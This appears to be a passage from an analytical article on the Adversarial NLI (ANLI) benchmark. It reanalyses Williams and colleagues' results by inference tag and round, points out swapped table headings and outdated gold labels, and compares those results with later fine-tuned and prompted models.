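They advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the model used to build it. This matters for the scores Williams and colleagues report, because four of their eight models are versions of BERT-Large or RoBERTa-Large.

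## Which kinds of inference were hardest for models, and is that still so?

Williams and colleagues ran eight models on the tagged development set. Three represented the target models: BERT-Large from round 1, and one randomly chosen RoBERTa model from each of the two later ensembles. The other five were among the best language models of 2019 and 2020, and had been fine-tuned (trained further on one particular task) using data from SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI.

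| Accuracy on the development sets | A1 | A2 | A3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (round 1 target) | 0% | 28% | 32% | 21% |
| RoBERTa (round 2 target) | 67% | 18% | 22% | 35% |
| RoBERTa (round 3 target) | 72% | 45% | 20% | 44% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 74% | 51% | 46% | 56% |
| BART-Large | 74% | 52% | 50% | 58% |
| XLNet-Large | 74% | 52% | 51% | 58% |
| ELECTRA-Large | 67% | 54% | 55% | 58% |
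| ALBERT-XXLarge | 76% | 57% | 57% | 63% |

ALBERT did best of the five models in every round, although it has the fewest parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The order of the others varied by round. ELECTRA was worst on A1 but second best on A3. RoBERTa-Large came last on A3, which crowdworkers had written to fool RoBERTa models.

### Two scores for each kind of inference

Accuracy counts only a model's top choice. Williams and colleagues wanted a finer measure, so for each tag they reported the correct-label probability, which is the probability the model gave to the gold label, averaged over the examples with that tag. They also reported the average entropy of the model's three probabilities:

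entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Suppose a model gives entailment 0.2, neutral 0.7 and contradiction 0.1, and the gold label is entailment. Its correct-label probability is 0.2 and its entropy is about 1.16 bits. Entropy is 0 when a model puts all the probability on one label, and reaches its maximum of about 1.58 bits when each of the three labels gets a third. It doesn't depend on which label is correct, so a model can have low entropy and be wrong.

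Williams and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign that a kind of inference is difficult, but in their results entropy varies much more between models than between tags. BART's entropy was between 0.12 and 0.14 bits on all five main top-level tags, and ELECTRA's was between 0.35 and 0.44, yet both models were 58% accurate. A model that always assigned one label a probability of nearly 99% would have an entropy of 0.12 bits. BART was therefore highly confident even though it got about two in five examples wrong, so the probability it assigned to the correct label is a better guide than entropy to which inferences were hard for it.

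### The published ranking

Williams and colleagues conclude that TRICKY was the hardest top-level tag for all models, followed by REASONING and REFERENCE. They found NUMERICAL and BASIC less difficult, but far from solved.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela wanted to separate subtags for inferences that are hard in themselves from subtags that models had rarely seen. Nobody had tagged the training data, so they used the development set to estimate how common each subtag was. Among the subtags that applied to roughly a tenth of examples or more, they name FACTS, COREFERENCE, NEGATION and SYNTACTIC as the hard ones, and reason that a shortage of examples can't explain the difficulty. Models also did badly on several rarer subtags, including COUNTING, IDIOMS, PRAGMATIC and EXHAUSTIFICATION, which could be hard or merely unfamiliar. Rarity doesn't always hurt, since models did fairly well on NAMES and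 CONTAINMENT, which were also rare.

In the 2020 preprint, Williams and colleagues tested a different and mostly weaker set of models alongside the three target models. They ranked REFERENCE as the hardest, followed by TRICKY and REASONING.

### Three columns with the wrong headings

The main results table in the 2022 paper and its appendix give three sets of scores under different headings. The main table's BASIC scores appear under REASONING in the appendix, its REFERENCE scores under BASIC, and its REASONING scores under REFERENCE. This is true for every model, so somebody seems to have put the headings in the wrong order.

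The subtag scores show that the appendix version is right. On A1, BART's scores for the REASONING subtags range from 0.70 to 0.86, and their average, weighted by how common each subtag is, is about 0.75. The appendix has 0.76 for REASONING as a whole, while the main table has 0.70, as low as the lowest subtag. The preprint's table has the same figures as the main table, under the same headings, for the three target models, so its low scores for REFERENCE may belong to BASIC.

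With the appendix's headings, the five newer models scored as follows over all three rounds.

| Correct-label probability | NUMERICAL | REASONING | BASIC | REFERENCE | TRICKY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| BART-Large | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| XLNet-Large | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
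| ALBERT-XXLarge | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

TRICKY is clearly the lowest score only for ALBERT. For the other four models, either BASIC or REFERENCE is lower. Moving the headings back doesn't make the published claim correct, because the TRICKY column is the same in both versions. Most of the gaps are also small. Each TRICKY score is an average over about 890 examples and has a standard error of up to 0.017, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two tags could easily be chance.

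### Why NUMERICAL looks easy

NUMERICAL has the highest score for all five models, but this is partly an effect of combining the rounds. A1 is much easier for these models than A2 and A3, and it contains about 39% of NUMERICAL examples, compared with 24% of BASIC ones. ALBERT's scores within each round look quite different from its overall scores.

| ALBERT's correct-label probability | A1 | A2 | A3 | All rounds |
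|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUMERICAL | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| REASONING | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| BASIC | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| REFERENCE | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| TRICKY | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

NUMERICAL comes first overall but has no clear lead in any round. If each tag's examples were split across the rounds in the same proportions as the development set, ALBERT's calculated scores would be between 0.61 and 0.64 on the first four tags and 0.55 on TRICKY. So ALBERT had a real weakness on TRICKY examples, and its scores on the other four tags did not clearly differ. Even then, the weakness was not universal, since RoBERTa-Large and BART both scored higher on TRICKY than on the other four tags on A3.

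Results by genre have the same problem. ALBERT assigned the correct label a probability of 0.64 on Wikipedia examples, 0.60 on how-to articles, 0.58 on news and 0.57 on fiction. Williams and colleagues call Wikipedia the least difficult genre, but the Wikipedia group includes all of A1. On A2, which is also entirely from Wikipedia, ALBERT's accuracy was 57%, the same as on the mixed genres of A3.

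### Which subtags stay hard within a round?

The same check changes the list of hard subtags. ALBERT's accuracy is a reasonable basis for comparison here, because the average probability a confident model assigns to the correct label is close to its accuracy.

| ALBERT-XXLarge | Share of examples | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all examples | 100% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| *Correct-label probability* | | | | |
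| FACTS | 24.0% | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SYNTACTIC | 10.5% | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| EXHAUSTIFICATION | 6.2% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| PRAGMATIC | 4.8% | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| COREFERENCE | 21.6% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| NEGATION | 10.7% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The subtags FACTS, PRAGMATIC and EXHAUSTIFICATION were hard for all five newer models. In every round, each model scored no higher on them than its overall accuracy, and usually well below it. All five also scored below their overall accuracy on SYNTACTIC in A1 and A2, but in A3 three of them scored slightly or clearly above it.

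COREFERENCE was close to average for most models in most rounds. It looks hard in the combined figures mainly because it is much more common in A3 than in A1. On NEGATION, all five models did worse than their average on the 56 or so examples in A1, but four of the five did better than average on A2.

Some of these groups are small. PRAGMATIC applies to only about 28 examples in A2, where BART's score of 0.26 could easily have been 0.1 higher or lower with different examples. The two experts also agreed poorly on the FACTS, SYNTACTIC and PRAGMATIC tags. They agreed better on EXHAUSTIFICATION, and scores for it were low throughout, so the best-supported weakness here is that these models had trouble recognizing when a text's list is meant to be complete.

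### The models made the same mistakes

Williams and colleagues also measured how similar the models' answers were. For any two of the five newer models, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.65, where 1 would mean identical outputs. These models' answers were less similar to the gold labels, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.47.

Two models will agree to some extent just because both are sometimes right. If that were the only reason, the correlation between them would be roughly the product of their correlations with the gold labels, which is between 0.14 and 0.19. The actual correlations are three to four times as high, so the models must have shared many of their errors. Williams and colleagues infer that large gains on ANLI "may require radically new ideas" and not just adjustments to the usual general training followed by fine-tuning.

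The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they might seem. The five models were fine-tuned on the same data, which could have led them to make the same errors. Similar models can also share errors that a larger model of the same type would avoid.

### Later models

At the time, the main alternative to fine-tuning was prompting, where a model gets the task as text, perhaps with a few solved examples, and answers without further training. GPT-3, the largest well-known model of 2020, did little better than guessing on ANLI when prompted. Williams and colleagues also noted that DeBERTa, a newer fine-tuned model, did not score above 70%.

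The table compares ALBERT with some later results. The ALBERT and 2024 results are for the development sets, and the DeBERTa results are for the test sets, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Model | Method | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-XXLarge (2022) | Fine-tuned | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| DeBERTa-large (2023) | Fine-tuned | 77.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| DeBERTa-large with CreAT (2023) | Fine-tuned | 78.7% | 66.9% | 62.3% |
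| Best of six Llama and Mistral models (2024) | Prompted with examples | – | – | At most 70% |
| Phi-4 (2026) | Prompted without examples | – | – | 61.5 (macro-F1) |
| Gemma 3 27B (2026) | Prompted with 24 examples | – | – | 66.8 (macro-F1) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, given graphs (2026) | Fine-tuned | – | 48.0% | 44.9% |

The DeBERTa results come from *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023), which introduced the extra training method CreAT. DeBERTa improved on ALBERT mostly on A2 and was only a few points better on A3.

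Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models without fine-tuning, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. All did poorly on A3 without solved examples and much better with even one, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. The larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%. ANLI was the hardest of the study's five datasets. Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the test material in training. Almost every ANLI example shared some wording with the training data, probably because the contexts come from public sources, but they found no convincing evidence that this had raised scores.

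Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, prompted six openly available models on A3 and reported macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the three labels and is usually close to accuracy when the labels are equally common. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5. The best result, 66.8, came from Gemma 3 27B with 24 examples. ALBERT, fine-tuned on ANLI's training set of more than 160,000 examples, reached 57% accuracy.

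The last row of the table is from an experiment on what a model loses when it cannot read the text. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) turned each context and hypothesis into a list of simple relations, such as "girl HasProperty young", and added related facts from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. They then fine-tuned a small model on these relations alone. It came within 1.9 points of the same model fine-tuned on ordinary text on SNLI's short captions, but was 9 to 14 points behind on ANLI. Boufouss and colleagues attribute the ANLI gap to details that a fixed set of relations tends to lose, such as a date, a comparison or an embedded clause. Adding about 600,000 training pairs from other datasets helped by only 0.6 points.

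Scores on A3 have risen since 2022, largely through bigger models and prompting. GPT-3 already used both, so the view that progress would need "radically new ideas" looks too pessimistic. The table probably understates current ability, because it leaves out the strongest models of 2026. Developers rarely publish the relevant figures. Madaan and colleagues found that, as of 2024, GPT-3 was the only major large language model whose release paper included an NLI score.

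No published study appears to have scored a large language model on each of Williams and colleagues' tags. The evidence that FACTS, PRAGMATIC and EXHAUSTIFICATION are hard comes from models with at most 406 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. It is unknown whether the same inferences are the hardest for today's models.

### Some of the answers are out of date or wrong

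A perfect reader would not score 100% on ANLI, because at least one label is out of date. The hypothesis that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old was true in 2019, when the target model wrongly answered contradiction. In 2026 the two films with that title are 48 and 22, so a current model that knows the date and subtracts correctly will answer contradiction and be marked wrong.

No one has published a count of these expired labels. The AGE subtag applies to 5.1% of examples, but many of those concern a person's age at death or some other fixed fact. Another clue is that Williams and colleagues found "ago" at the end of a sentence 24 times in A2's 1,000 hypotheses. A claim that something happened "more than five years ago" stays true, but a claim that it happened exactly five years ago does not. Testers could avoid most of the problem by telling the model to assume the year is 2019.

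Other labels were doubtful from the start. Over all three rounds, the main annotator tagged 2.6% of examples as ERROR and 5.0% as AMBIGUITY. A perfect reader who missed every ERROR example and matched the gold label on half of the ambiguous ones would score about 95%, or 94% on A3. That estimate depends heavily on who tagged the examples. In the 300 examples that both experts tagged, the main annotator rejected 8 gold labels and the second rejected 17.

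The five newer models had correct-label probabilities of only 0.39 to 0.49 on ERROR examples, lower than on any top-level tag. In some of those apparent failures, the model was presumably right.

Doubtful labels matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining errors. When Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MNLI, they found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same "wrong" label as the model. ANLI still had more room for improvement than MNLI in 2024. If the ceiling on A3 is 94%, a model scoring 70% still has 24 points of errors that the ERROR and AMBIGUITY tags can't explain, though expired labels may account for a few of them.
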